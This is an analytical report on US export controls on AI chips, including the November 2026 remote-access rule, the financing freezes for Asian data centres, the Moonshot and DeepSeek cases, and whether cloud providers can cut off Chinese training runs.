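Lenders reacted before the shipment halt. By November 17, bankers reviewing deals with Chinese customers had declined them or put them on hold, according to The Business Times' *‘Data centre financing may hit the brakes’* (2026). Data centre companies in the Asia-Pacific region had borrowed about $49 billion since 2023. Bloomberg reported on November 25 that four loans totalling $7.8 billion faced delays, extra reviews or missing lenders. El Financiero's *¿Se ‘enfría’ el negocio de la IA?* (2026) is a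 Spanish version of Bloomberg's reporting. The details below come from two secondary accounts, Faisal's *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (2026) and CFi.CN's *美AI芯片新规重挫亚洲数据中心融资 数百亿贷款骤停* (2026). The four loan amounts add up to Bloomberg's total.

| Borrower | Loan | Chinese customer | What lenders did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge Data Centres, for sites in Malaysia | $6.6 billion | ByteDance | Some paused to make further checks |
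| Aolani, a cloud company in Singapore | $480 million | ByteDance | Several are reassessing the loan |
| Digital Halo, for a site in Malaysia | $372 million | Alibaba | One bank decided not to underwrite it |
| A data centre in Thailand | $300 million | Not named | A private credit fund withdrew |

Faisal found no report that any of the four deals had collapsed, and neither account mentions an interrupted training run. Most of the pressure falls on future purchases. Lenders increasingly want proof of a US export licence before releasing money for chips, according to The News International's *US chip curbs trigger bank scrutiny of Asia AI data centres* (2026). Singapore bankers told Bloomberg that loans for chips in the region could slow by six to twelve months.

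The Bridge loan is a partial exception. Dina (2026) reports in *US banks add chip-curbs clause to Bain data centre loan* that Citigroup and JPMorgan added export-control terms to the loan, and Faisal writes that a breach could let the lenders declare a default. A default could disrupt a running data centre, though probably not within the few months a training run lasts.

Moonshot's case fits the pattern most clearly, but some of its details are second-hand. The original report, The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*, cites two sources as saying that Moonshot gave up a deal for Blackwell chips, Nvidia's recent generation, in an Indonesian data centre after the US announced its rule. The Chinese essay on Huxiu adds that the chips were B300s and that Moonshot planned to start using them in 2027 at the earliest. It also says Moonshot wanted them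 for its next model, Kimi K4, but cites only unnamed reports for this.

Earlier reporting makes that link plausible. *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* (Chen, 2026), which also relays a press report, reports that in late July K4 was still being planned, would be much larger than K3 and needed more Blackwell chips. If the 2027 date is right, no run could have been in progress on the Indonesian cluster when Moonshot left the deal.

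Moonshot's $150 million lease was much smaller than Tencent's. At the roughly $14,000 per chip per year that Tencent would have paid, $150 million would rent around 10,000 chips for one year or 2,000 for five, so Moonshot may be able to find a replacement of that size. It has already asked European data centres about training clusters, although it mainly wanted chips for serving users, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*.

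All this evidence is only a few weeks old, and a stopped run might go unreported. Operators that already serve Chinese companies have until February 2027 to obtain a licence, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia asks partners to hold server shipments to Southeast Asia* (2026). Interruptions could still follow if those operators don't get one.

### DeepSeek's attempt to train on Huawei chips

A shortage can also change how a developer trains a model. DeepSeek, a developer in Hangzhou, trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 Nvidia H800s. The H800 is a reduced version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China until US rules blocked it too. DeepSeek reported that it never had to return to an earlier checkpoint during the run.

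In 2025, Huawei sent engineers to DeepSeek's offices to help train a reasoning model, R2, on Huawei's Ascend chips. Huxiu, drawing on the Financial Times, reported that the work ran into instability, software problems and slow communication between chips. DeepSeek postponed R2 repeatedly and delayed training another model for generating images and other media. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had returned to Nvidia chips for training and kept Huawei's for serving users. It also reported that Chinese authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to use domestic chips, so the shortage was not the only reason for the attempt.

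Of these cases, this one comes closest to a control disrupting training already under way. But DeepSeek's trouble came from the substitute chips. Nobody had switched off or removed its existing Nvidia chips, and it could go back to using them.

DeepSeek has since adapted its models to Chinese hardware. In August 2025 it released V3.1, which stores numbers in a format that the company designed for the next generation of domestic chips. V4 followed on April 24, 2026, and its largest version, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters (weights). Huxiu reports that V4-Pro went through post-training (the stages after pretraining) on a cluster of about 1,000 Ascend 910C chips.

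That is progress from 2025, when the problems included basic stability, but it doesn't establish that Ascend chips can handle the pretraining of a frontier model, which usually needs many more chips working in step for much longer. Serving the model was also difficult. When DeepSeek launched V4-Pro, it said a lack of high-end computing limited how many requests it could handle, and that prices would fall once Huawei's newer Ascend 950 systems shipped in volume later in the year.

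About sixteen months passed between DeepSeek's V3 and V4. Moonshot, which searched abroad for Nvidia chips, took twelve months to go from K2, with 1 trillion parameters, to K3, with 2.8 trillion. Two companies are too few to isolate the effect of the chips, but the difference is what one would expect if substitutes for Nvidia chips slow development.

### Does the delay compound?

Some people argue that controls only postpone the next model, while others argue that each delay makes the next delay longer. Simple arithmetic suggests that which view is right depends on how long the cut in supply lasts.

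Suppose two developers start with equal effective computing, meaning their chips multiplied by their efficiency, and better algorithms make both three times as efficient each year. The first developer's stock of chips also grows 2.5-fold each year, while the second gets no new chips. The first developer's effective computing therefore grows 7.5-fold a year, and the second's grows threefold. The second developer takes 22 months to reach the level the first reached in 12, a delay of 10 months, and 44 months to reach the level the first reached in 24, a delay of 20 months.

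If the cut lasts for only one year, and the second developer's stock then grows as fast as its rival's, the second developer reaches each new level about five and a half months late from then on. In this model that delay stays fixed, whereas under a permanent cut it would grow every year.

The model probably understates the compounding, because developers need chips for the experiments that improve their algorithms. If the second developer's algorithms improved only twofold a year, it would need almost three years to reach its rival's 12-month level. The gap in chips for experiments is large. Huxiu recounts that Moonshot's researchers were shocked when the American researcher Nathan Lambert mentioned, half jokingly, that an ordinary researcher at OpenAI might have several thousand H100-equivalents.

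But good algorithms also spread between companies, and scarcity gives developers a reason to find more of them. Lambert described K3 as the product of an environment short of chips. Huxiu cites a November 2026 report by Menlo Ventures, an American investment firm, in which 89% of US companies' spending on open models went to Chinese ones, with a 61% share for Kimi alone. Years of chip controls evidently did not stop Chinese developers from making models that American companies pay for. But these figures compare open models only with each other, so they don't measure how far the Chinese models trail the best closed ones, or how good they would be with more chips.

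Smuggling weakens the case for compounding, because it means the flow of chips never fell to zero. Nanos and colleagues estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. If a whole site draws 2,000 watts per chip, that would be around 750,000 chips, many times what a large run needs. The estimate is rough because much of it comes from mismatched trade statistics, which also include ordinary servers. Individual cases are also hard to confirm: documents seen by Bloomberg show Moonshot renting 32 servers with banned B300 chips inside China, but the company disputes them (Stan, 2026, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*).

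In the longer run, the length of the delay depends mostly on how quickly Chinese manufacturers can replace the lost supply. Lau said the new rule "sets everyone back in China", but he called the domestic chip industry's progress very fast and expects Chinese companies to rely on its chips eventually, though Tencent has an interest in reassuring its investors. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, estimated in October 2026 that overseas data centres could provide about a third of China's AI computing by the end of 2027. If Chinese companies lost all of that capacity, they would return to the same level in about five months if their remaining stock grew 2.5-fold a year, or in a year if it grew by 50% a year.

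## Can export controls reach chips that are already installed?

Export controls can apply to installed chips, but usually only when the chips' location, owner or use changes. If a cluster stays in place and keeps training models for the same customer, the controls give a government few grounds to intervene.

The United States narrowed this gap on 19 November 2026 with a rule on foreign data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. A data centre that takes on such customers now needs a licence once it provides them with more than a set amount of computing. A data centre that already had such customers has 90 days to get a licence, and the stated penalty for not getting one is a restriction on future exports. A 90-day training run that began before the rule took effect could therefore finish before the deadline.

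### What the law regulates

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, administers the controls on AI chips. Its authority covers exports, reexports and in-country transfers, according to the bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026). An export sends an item out of the United States, a reexport sends it from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer changes its user or use within a single foreign country.

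US jurisdiction over a chip continues after delivery, even for advanced chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan with American technology and that are installed in a data centre in Malaysia. But BIS can normally require a licence only for an export, reexport or transfer, and a step of training is none of these. An operator that received its chips lawfully and hasn't changed how it uses them therefore needs no new licence to continue a training run.

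Several things can bring the law back into play after delivery:

- The owner moves the chips to another country, which is a reexport.
- The owner sells them to another company in the same country, which is an in-country transfer.
- The operator puts them to a new use that the rules restrict. This is also an in-country transfer, even though the chips stay where they are.
- The operator breaks a condition of the export licence.
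- The operator learns that somebody exported the chips illegally.

An operator in the middle of a run has little reason to move or sell its chips, so the last three matter most here.

Licence conditions can bind a buyer for years. In January 2026 BIS began to review exports to China of chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200 case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them. The policy covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). The conditions in the Federal Register (2026) require the company that receives the chips to screen its customers and prevent unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. This requirement restricts who may use an installed chip, but a Chinese developer that trains its own model on chips it bought under such a licence doesn't violate it.

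### Illegally exported chips and bans on servicing

The strictest rule on installed hardware is General Prohibition Ten of the export regulations. It forbids anyone to use, store, sell or service an item they know was exported in violation of the rules, so knowingly running a smuggled chip can be an offence.

BIS applied the same idea to Chinese chips in May 2025. It warned that using certain advanced ones, such as Huawei's Ascend 910C, could bring substantial criminal and administrative penalties, according to Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. DeepSeek later reportedly used the 910C for the post-training of V4-Pro. A Chinese company that trains in China on Chinese chips evidently has little to fear from the US ban. The ban matters more to companies that do business with the United States or need its technology.

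The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has been careful with foreign data centres that may hold unlicensed chips. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, even if the chips go to a third country. Many exporters were unsure whether this requirement still applied after May 2025, when BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, a broader regulation into which it had moved part of the requirement. *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), which BIS issued on 31 May, confirmed that the requirement still applied.

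That answer implied that some data centres were running chips that had arrived without a required licence. BIS said that, "until further notice", the guidance does not require "bona fide" operators who otherwise follow the regulations to stop using or servicing those chips. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* (2026) reads this as a sign that continued use would not violate General Prohibition Ten. The protection is thin, though, because, as Holland & Knight (2026) point out, the guidance does not define a bona fide operator or give a timeline.

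In May 2026, the United States had a legal argument for stopping installed chips but chose not to use it. It could reverse that decision with another notice, although the operator or the operator's own government would still have to comply.

A ban on servicing would work more slowly. When the United States tightened its controls in October 2022, it also restricted Americans' support for advanced chip factories in China, and US toolmakers withdrew engineers from some of them. Chip factories need constant support from the companies that built their machines, but an AI cluster needs much less from its vendors, since a 90-day run with no replacement chips would probably finish only about a day late. Losing the vendor's engineers and software updates would delay the run more if the cluster were new and still unreliable.

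Replacement parts are also exports, but the regulations contain an exception that allows defective parts to be replaced without a new licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024) addresses the use of this exception for advanced chips. Among other limits, the exception doesn't cover parts sent to countries that the United States lists as sponsors of terrorism. End-use controls can also override such exceptions, so an operator with Chinese customers can't assume that its replacement parts will arrive.

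### Is renting out a chip an export?

For most of the history of cloud computing, US export controls did not cover remote use of installed chips. In January 2009, BIS issued an advisory opinion that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to the export regulations, and it reaffirmed that position in 2014. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) describes similar opinions on software. BIS held that no export had taken place if a foreign user ran a program on an American server but could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

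The reasoning made sense for a law about goods, because the chip stays in the data centre and the customer receives only the results of a computation. But it allowed a Chinese company to rent a cluster in Malaysia that the company could not have bought and shipped to Shanghai. According to Wiley, the regulations did not generally bar this before November 2026.

In May 2025, BIS had already warned exporters in guidance that they might need a licence for AI chips if they knew the chips would be used to train a model that could support military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The law firm Jenner & Block considered that month's guidance, including the warning about Chinese chips, largely a restatement of existing policy.

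A foreign company that trains such a model for a Chinese customer may be added to the Entity List even if it has violated no export rule, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. Suppliers would then need a licence to sell it controlled goods, so it would struggle to buy more chips but would keep the ones it already had.

The 2025 guidance also depends on what a model could be used for, which is hard to determine while the model is training. A general-purpose language model may help with military intelligence whether or not its developer intends it to. An exporter would have to know about that possible use when it shipped the chips, possibly years before the training run.

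### The November 2026 rule

The rule that took effect on 19 November depends on where the customer's headquarters are and how much computing it gets, which are easier to establish. It is an interim final rule, meaning that it applies at once and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) takes comments afterwards. BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes its purpose as preventing companies from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries.

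The main provision, section 744.24 of the export regulations, is an end-use control. A supplier needs a licence to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows that they will go into a data centre that provides a significant volume of computing to covered companies. A company is covered if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in a place under a US arms embargo, such as China or Hong Kong. In export law, knowledge includes being aware that something is very likely, so a supplier can't protect itself by not asking. BIS will review applications case by case.

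The most detailed account of the other terms is Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

Computing is significant if it exceeds 12,000,000 TPP in total. Below that threshold, a data centre can serve Chinese companies without a licence under this section, though other rules may still apply.

**Linked data centres.** The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several linked ones. Sites are linked if a network lets them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. This should prevent an operator from splitting one large training run among small sites, because chips in the same run have to exchange results continually. It may not stop a developer from renting small clusters from unconnected operators and running separate experiments on each.

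The control also applies when an operator changes how it uses chips it already has, even if the operator took no part in the original export.

Building a controlled chip into a foreign-made server doesn't free it from US export controls. Foreign products with only a small share of controlled American content are often exempt from US export rules, but that exemption doesn't apply to servers containing these chips.

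The licence requirement doesn't apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops and social media companies use to choose what each user sees. BIS considers them a lesser threat to national security. The exemption could be difficult to police because the same chips can run a recommender and train a language model on the same day. An official would have to inspect the workload or trust the operator's account of it.

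The control covers finished AI chips, the servers that contain them, and related software and technology, but not high-bandwidth memory (HBM) shipped separately. This exclusion doesn't affect a training run in progress, because the run doesn't need separately shipped HBM.

The rule also now requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final customer is, unless the recipient is a US company and the exporter files reports. For 30 days, a separate clause protects some shipments that were already on their way. These provisions affect new deliveries, including the ones that Chinese companies lost in November.

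The rule also formally ends most of the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS never enforced. It removes a special export category for the weights of advanced models, so a Chinese tenant that has to leave a foreign data centre faces one fewer obstacle to taking its checkpoint with it.

### How many chips is 12 million TPP?

An H100 has a TPP of roughly 15,800, so the threshold corresponds to about 760 H100s. Fewer of the newer chips are needed to reach it. Nvidia rates the B200 at about 4,500 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of 36,000, so 334 of them exceed the threshold. Five of Nvidia's 72-chip racks would exceed it too.

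| Cluster | Chips | Approximate TPP | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just under the threshold | 759 H100s | 12 million | 1 |
| The cluster in *From Detection to Recovery* | 504 B200s | 18 million | 1.5 |
| DeepSeek's cluster for V3 | 2,048 H800s | 32 million | 2.7 |
| The example used throughout | 20,000 H100s | 316 million | 26 |
| OpenAI's cluster for GPT-6 Astra | More than 100,000 Grace Blackwells | At least 3.6 billion | At least 300 |

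The row for DeepSeek is based on the assumption that an H800 does arithmetic as fast as an H100, because Nvidia slowed the H800's connections to other chips, and TPP doesn't include connection speed.

Every frontier cluster is far above the threshold. At 40% utilisation, 759 H100s, which fit under it, would perform about 2.4 × 10^24 operations in 90 days, around a twenty-fifth of the example run. That is enough for fine-tuning, many experiments and pretraining a modest model. It is also more than twice what Scher and colleagues would allow in their proposed treaty, so the US threshold is too high to be the limit for a pause of that kind.

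### New customers and existing ones

For a run in progress, the most important question is whether the data centre was already serving covered companies when BIS published the rule.

Suppose an operator in Malaysia bought 20,000 chips in 2025 and rented them to a European company. When that contract ends in December 2026, the operator wants to rent the whole cluster to a company from Beijing. The chips don't move, but the new rental needs a licence, although the old one didn't. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the owner, the operator or any other party making the transfer must get the licence. The operator would break the law by starting the service without it. In this case the control reaches installed chips, but it prevents a new run from starting rather than stopping one already in progress.

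Now suppose the same operator had rented the cluster to the Beijing company in September 2026, and a 90-day run was under way when the rule appeared. The operator has until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence if it wants to continue the service. If it doesn't get one, it will "face future export restrictions", which apply to chips it has yet to receive. The provision doesn't set a daily penalty for continued service or order the operator to disconnect the customer.

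The wording probably reflects the limits of the law. If the operator already has the chips and the tenant already has access, continuing the contract involves no obvious export, reexport or transfer. BIS can deny the operator anything more, and it uses that threat to influence a service it may not be able to regulate directly.

| What happens | When the licence is due | Effect on a run in progress |
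|---|---|---|
| A supplier ships chips to a data centre that serves covered companies above the threshold | Before the shipment | Delays replacements and planned additions |
| A data centre starts serving them above the threshold on chips it already has | Before the service starts | None, because the run has not begun there |
| A data centre was already serving them above the threshold before 19 November | By 17 February 2027 | None required before that date |
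| A data centre serves them below the threshold | No licence under this section | None |

The grace period is about as long as many large runs. Even a 90-day run that started on 18 November, the day before the rule took effect, would end on 16 February, one day before the deadline.

A longer run would not finish before the deadline. A nine-month run that began on 1 November, for example, would still have five and a half months to go. If the operator had no licence by then but kept the service going, the run could continue on the same chips. Replacement chips for such a data centre have needed a licence since 19 November. If none arrived between then and the end of the run, and chips failed at the 9% annual rate from the Llama 3 data, the run would finish about eight days late.

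A developer that has to move to a new data centre during a run is in a worse position, because the new data centre would be starting a service and would need a licence before it could provide more than the threshold. The rule is therefore more likely to obstruct a run after an interruption than to cause the interruption. An operator can still end the contract early even if the law doesn't require it to, and a developer with a long run can't count on the operator to accept the risk of continuing.

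### Were earlier deployments legal?

The rule also includes claims about the legal status of data centres that gave Chinese companies remote access in the past. Morrison Foerster call these claims significant but contestable. They matter because, under General Prohibition Ten, using or servicing unlawfully exported chips could itself be a violation for anyone who knows the facts. That would give BIS a much more direct way to stop a run than the threat to future supplies, which it has to rely on mainly if the original exports were lawful.

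The argument for illegality probably has to start with the licence requirement of November 2023, which covers chips that are "for" a company headquartered in China. If an operator in Singapore orders 20,000 chips because a Chinese company has agreed to rent all of them for five years, the chips could plausibly be called "for" the Chinese company. The rule's description of the new control as "a logical extension of existing controls" fits this view fairly well.

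The opposing argument is that the Singapore operator buys, owns and runs the chips, and its tenant receives a service. Starting in 2009, BIS repeatedly declined to treat such a service as an export, and companies signed long contracts on that basis. Wiley agrees with this reading of the law as it stood before November, and adds that the new rule narrows BIS's old position but doesn't entirely overturn it.

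The second view seems stronger for ordinary rentals. If chips rented to a Chinese company had always needed a licence, BIS would have had much less need for a new control, and it would be odd to give providers who were already breaking the rules 90 days to apply. The first view is more plausible where the foreign operator was only a front or the Chinese company controlled the chips in practice. A court might have to decide case by case, which could easily take longer than a training run.

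Uncertainty alone may prompt some operators to act. Hogan Lovells explain that, under the older requirement, BIS can penalise an exporter that did not know who the chips were for. The exporter is liable even if it was careful, so it has a reason to avoid customers it has doubts about.

### Can the United States enforce the rule?

Enforcement depends on information that foreign companies hold. Customs records show that servers were shipped to Malaysia, but not who logged in to them six months later. The data centre's operator knows who pays its bills, but that customer may be a local firm that resells the capacity. The rule covers indirect access and requires companies to investigate who owns their customers, which puts most of the work on operators and suppliers.

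Smuggling is a reason to doubt that the US government could enforce controls on remote access to installed chips. If Nanos and colleagues are right about the scale of smuggling into China, the government struggled to enforce the simpler rule against shipping chips there. Remote access leaves less evidence than moving a chip across a border, and a customer can set it up in an afternoon.

It is also unclear who will run the new system. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, who said "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". BIS still has to process the licences and interpret the terms, and it may have to defend choices that other departments made.

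The government's main advantage is that most data centre companies want to keep buying American chips. At the price Tencent would have paid Oracle, an operator with 20,000 chips would earn about $280 million a year from renting them to a Chinese company. That is probably less than a growing operator would lose if it could never buy another Nvidia system. The threat of losing access to new chips is weaker against a company that has all the chips it wants or plans to leave the business when its current lease ends. Such a company could let a run finish and accept the restriction.

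The United States has also threatened the countries where the data centres are. If a government tolerates evasion, US officials may consider import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips and a lower status for the country in the US export control system. They may also put the companies involved on the Entity List. These measures would give the Malaysian or Thai authorities, who can enter the data centres, a reason to help.

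Until 10 January 2027, putting a company on the Entity List doesn't automatically restrict sales to its subsidiaries. BIS extended the list's restrictions to affiliates of certain listed companies in 2025, then suspended the change for a year. In November 2026 it prolonged the suspension to the January date. Section 744.24 avoids this problem for Chinese tenants because it depends on where the ultimate parent has its headquarters.

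Some Chinese tenants could lose access well before 17 February, even if BIS does not act. *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026) reports that some Asian operators had started offering their capacity to American customers by late November.

### What could still change

In early December, when the rule was just over two weeks old, no licence under section 744.24 and no amendment to it appeared to have become public. The lack of public licences is only weak evidence that none had been granted, because the government generally keeps individual applications confidential. Companies can comment until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster advise them to comment on the size of the threshold and the way it adds up linked sites. The comment period ends 29 days before existing providers need their licences, which leaves BIS little time to revise the rule first.

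BIS could also extend the deadline or grant licences that let current contracts continue until they expire, and either would allow longer runs to finish. A licence could carry conditions, such as a limit on computing or a ban on training above a certain size, which would bind the operator while the chips were in use.

A larger change would have to come from Congress. On 12 January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS authority over foreign persons' remote access to controlled items through the internet or cloud services. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) links the bill to what many see as a gap in BIS's current powers.

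For a run in progress, the Act could matter more than the November rule. The present control depends on a transfer of chips, including a change in their use. The Act would let BIS control access, so it could require a licence for every month of a cloud service, even if the customer, the chips and the workload stayed the same. A provider that continued without a licence would break the law directly, instead of risking its future supplies.

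The Act could also cover data centres inside the United States. A chip that an American company buys and installs there has never left the country, so section 744.24 apparently doesn't apply when a Chinese company rents it.

But the Act would only give BIS the power to write such rules. The agency would still have to decide which customers and uses to cover and whether to allow another grace period. Wise (2026), in *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, expects more scrutiny of cloud contracts with foreign users and advises providers to verify their customers and document individual transactions. Those records would help BIS find a run it wanted to stop.

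The bill still needs the Senate's approval and the president's signature. Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* lists Republicans David McCormick and Tom Cotton and Democrats Ron Wyden and Chris Coons as the sponsors and cosponsors of the Senate version, so it has support in both parties. On 4 December, Nanos and colleagues still listed it as pending legislation. If the Senate doesn't pass the bill before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it and win another vote in the House.

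## Can a run on rented chips be cut off, and can it resume elsewhere?

A company that rents out chips can stop a developer's training run within minutes by closing the developer's account. If the developer has a copy of its latest checkpoint elsewhere, it can continue the run once it finds another cluster of similar size. Finding one might take a few days or most of a year. The search has become much harder for Chinese developers since November 2026, when the United States began requiring licences for large rentals to them in foreign data centres.

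### What a provider controls

A developer that rents a cluster works through systems that belong to the provider:

- **Accounts.** Engineers log in with credentials that the provider issues and can revoke.
- **Job scheduling.** The scheduler assigns machines to each job. The provider can end a job and refuse to start it again.
- **Network.** If the provider disconnects the network between the chips, synchronous training stops at the current step.
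- **Storage.** The training data and checkpoints often sit on the provider's disks.

Heim and Egan (2023) write in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* that a cloud customer receives computing power only from moment to moment and the provider can restrict it or shut it off at any stage, whereas the seller of an exported chip has no comparable way to change how the buyer uses it. The paper was a comment to the US Commerce Department on its export rules, and Heim was then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation.

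The provider's control over a run depends on the contract. A tenant that leases whole servers for several years may run its own scheduler and storage, so the provider would have to disconnect the network or the power to stop a run. Many AI chips belong to "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting them out. Some neoclouds keep their servers in another company's building, and either the neocloud or its landlord can end a run there.

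A developer that owns its cluster and the building doesn't depend on anyone else's accounts or scheduler. An outsider could stop its run only by acting on the electricity supply, the site or the company itself.

### Who trains on rented chips?

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their computing power, while Google, Meta and xAI train mostly on chips they own. If every American cloud provider closed its customers' accounts, OpenAI and Anthropic would lose their training runs, but the other three companies could continue theirs.

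| Developer | Where its large runs take place | Who could end access |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic | Mostly rented clusters | Their cloud providers |
| Google, Meta and xAI | Mostly their own clusters | No outside provider |
| Alibaba and ByteDance | Partly in rented clusters in Southeast Asia | Foreign operators, for that part |
| Moonshot AI | Probably rented clusters, at least partly abroad | Its providers |
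| DeepSeek | Clusters in China | No foreign provider |

The entry for Moonshot is uncertain. *The US is mapping how China rents the Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a White House official accused the company in the summer of 2026 of using restricted Nvidia chips remotely through an unnamed party in Thailand. DeepSeek is the clearest case of a Chinese developer that kept its training in China. Huxiu, citing the Financial Times, reports that DeepSeek insisted on doing so while Alibaba and ByteDance trained their newest models in Southeast Asia.

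Some Chinese companies have rented chips further away. A ByteDance subsidiary leased 2,304 B200 chips in northern Norway from May 2025. Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, according to *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026), an article for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

Tan also describes a smaller case, in which the Shanghai start-up INF Tech used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia. He considers that enough to fine-tune frontier models but orders of magnitude too few to train new ones. The second claim seems too strong, since DeepSeek pretrained V3 on 2,048 slower chips. The largest runs of 2026 use many times more, though.

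Nobody has published a count of how much Chinese training takes place abroad, but estimates of computing power give a rough idea. The Institute for Progress estimated that Chinese companies could use about 1 million H100-equivalents remotely by the end of 2026, three-quarters of them in Southeast Asia. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's total at about 2.7 million H100-equivalents by adding up chip shipments, smuggling, domestic production and Western cloud access, and at about 2.8 million by starting from the work that Chinese companies do with their chips. If these estimates describe roughly the same period, a little over a third of the total was abroad.

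The share for large training runs was probably higher. According to Huxiu, Chinese companies pretrained models abroad, then brought the weights home and served users from domestic chips. A fair guess is that between a third and two-thirds of China's large-scale training ran on foreign clusters before the November rule.

### Customer checks and thresholds

Heim and Egan argued in 2023 that governments should selectively control access to AI chips through cloud providers. They proposed that providers verify the identity of any customer whose use exceeds a set amount of computing, a practice that banks call "know your customer". Providers would refuse to rent that much computing to companies on the US Entity List. For smaller customers, the government would collect figures every six months on how much computing each region was renting.

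Providers already measure each customer's use for billing, so these checks wouldn't require them to read anyone's code or data. But a bill shows how much computing a customer used, not what for. A company that serves millions of users can use as many chips as one that trains a frontier model.

Heim and Egan argued against a wider ban partly because digital restrictions can be imposed quickly. If the government could cut off a whole country quickly once a serious danger appeared, it didn't need to do so in advance. They also expected an early ban to send customers to less regulated countries and encourage China to develop its own chips.

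They supported setting the threshold at 10^26 operations, as in President Biden's executive order of October 2023. The example run of 20,000 chips would stay below it, at 6 × 10^25. A run on 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation would reach it after 29 days. A provider that waited until usage passed the threshold would discover the customer's plans about a month into the run, so it would have to make its checks when the customer signed the contract.

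The executive order required the Commerce Department to propose rules for US providers to report foreign customers that trained large models. *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) listed these checks among the first American regulations based on computing power. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The government seems to have collected little of this information in the meantime. Stanciuc reported that in August 2026, after the release of Kimi K3, the enforcement arm of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began listing the countries where Chinese companies were using Nvidia chips remotely.

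The November 2026 rule revived customer checks by tying them to chip supply. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that foreign data centres serving companies from countries such as China, Russia and Iran must now identify their end users. Huxiu explains that if a data centre can't or won't provide customer information, BIS may presume that the exporter knew of a violation.

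This restriction is much broader than the one Heim and Egan recommended. The rule counts the chips a data centre provides, and a customer just under the limit would need about ten years to perform 10^26 operations. It also applies to every company headquartered in China, whereas Heim and Egan advised against restricting whole countries at that stage.

But it leaves out data centres in the United States. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies can even build their own there and use them from abroad. Tan suspects that these companies prefer other countries because the US government can collect intelligence more easily on US soil.

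Tan sees drawbacks to acting too early. A cut-off gives the United States leverage only while Chinese companies depend on rented American chips, and imposing one gives those companies a reason to end that dependence. US intelligence agencies might also lose a way to see what the companies are training.

### How quickly providers have acted

Deciding to cut off a customer usually takes longer than cutting them off. No provider is publicly known to have stopped a frontier training run, so the best evidence comes from cases involving other kinds of customers.

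The European Union sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, on 18 July 2025. Microsoft stopped its services about four days later, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff*. Employees lost their email and messaging accounts. Nayara also said it had lost access to its own data and proprietary tools (S&P Global, 2025).

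Nayara went to the Delhi High Court, and Microsoft restored the services two days after the court issued a notice, before the scheduled hearing, according to WorldECR (2025). The interruption lasted about eight days. A training run on the same account would have stopped for as long and then resumed from its last checkpoint. The case also shows that a cut-off is less likely to last when the provider does business in the customer's country, where a court can order it to honour the contract.

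Amazon's cloud business acted faster in January 2021, when it dropped the social network Parler with about a day's notice. This is one of the earlier cases in Open's *Who Holds the Kill Switch?*. Parler took about five weeks to relaunch, mostly because it had to find a new host and rebuild the service there.

The most recent case is closer to AI training, but the cutoff was slower. On 23 November 2026 the United States added Megaspeed, a Singapore neocloud accused of diverting Nvidia chips to China, to the Entity List. DayOne, the landlord of a Megaspeed unit in Malaysia, began contacting its lenders the next day, but said it would formally end its relationship with the unit within 90 days (Faisal, 2026, *DayOne Cuts Ties With Megaspeed's Malaysian Unit as Nvidia Chip Fallout Widens*). The story comes from Bloomberg's unnamed sources, and Reuters could not immediately verify it (*DayOne cuts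 ties with MegaSpeed after US chip curbs, Bloomberg News reports*, 2026).

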